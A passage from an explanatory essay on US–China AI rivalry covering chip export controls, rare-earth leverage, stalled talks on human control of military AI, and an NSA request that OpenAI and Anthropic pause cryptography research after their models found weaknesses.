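Export controls are closer to coercion, because they are meant to hold a rival back. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep them from its armed forces. The Trump administration has been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The United States had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies by the time Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to the podcast AI, Honestly. But no chips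 had been delivered, because the Chinese government had told companies not to buy them. It worried about depending on American chips and objected to a rule that would send them through American territory first.

The American offer to sell China these chips looks like an attempt to earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, and China turned it down to avoid that dependence. A government determined to keep the largest possible military lead would be unlikely to sell its rival these chips. Other chip controls remained in force in late November.

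China has also used its position in the supply chain. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. It suspended the controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, where Washington also made concessions. China was behind in AI but had forced the United States to bargain without threatening war. As long as China can do this, and can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the American lead falls well short of a decisive advantage. American restraint towards China in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would behave if it had such an advantage.

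China's restraint is just as hard to interpret. It hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has regularly used force abroad since then. If China had been ahead in AI in 2026, there might have been no Iran war, but the reason could have been China's different foreign policy rather than any difference in the technology.

### Talks on human control

The United States and China both say that people should stay in charge of military AI, but they have become less willing to sign international statements on it. Countries have tried to agree on responsible military use at a series of summits. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the following year, the United States supported a more detailed document and China did not. In February 2026, in the Spanish city of A Coruña, 35 of the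 85 countries present signed a set of principles. The United States and China did not sign, even though the principles, like the earlier texts, were not legally binding.

The United States and China have done somewhat better in private. Their 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was narrow and included no way to check compliance. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The centre, part of Tsinghua University, has held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

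If American forces had boarded the ship, an official channel would have let Washington quickly tell Beijing that it had acted on a false report, and Beijing might have believed it. The channel would help much less with a deliberate attack, since a government planning one would use the same channel to deny it.

### A capability kept back

In late 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and military orders secret, and the companies told the American government about them. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

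The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

A government interested only in prestige would have wanted the world to see such a discovery. But the NSA's request fits two different aims, both part of the agency's job. The United States may want time to repair vulnerable systems before criminals and rivals attack them, or it may want to read other countries' messages while those countries still trust their codes. A foreign government can't tell which aim is behind the request, and it can learn from the published statement only that American companies have found something.

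This kind of secrecy has a precedent. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack codes. They strengthened the standard against it but kept the method secret after talking to the NSA, partly to preserve the American advantage over other countries. The secret lasted some fifteen years, until academic researchers published the same method around 1990.

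One country's lead probably wouldn't last long now. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Chinese models trail American ones by months, and Chinese developers now know there are weaknesses to look for.

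The findings also matter for nuclear deterrence, because Fearon expects strong encryption to help protect command networks. A government that doubts its codes can use printed random keys instead. No computer can break messages encrypted this way if each key is truly random, stays secret and is used only once. The keys are slow and awkward to distribute, especially to submarines, but a nuclear power that feared losing contact with its weapons would have good reason to produce them.
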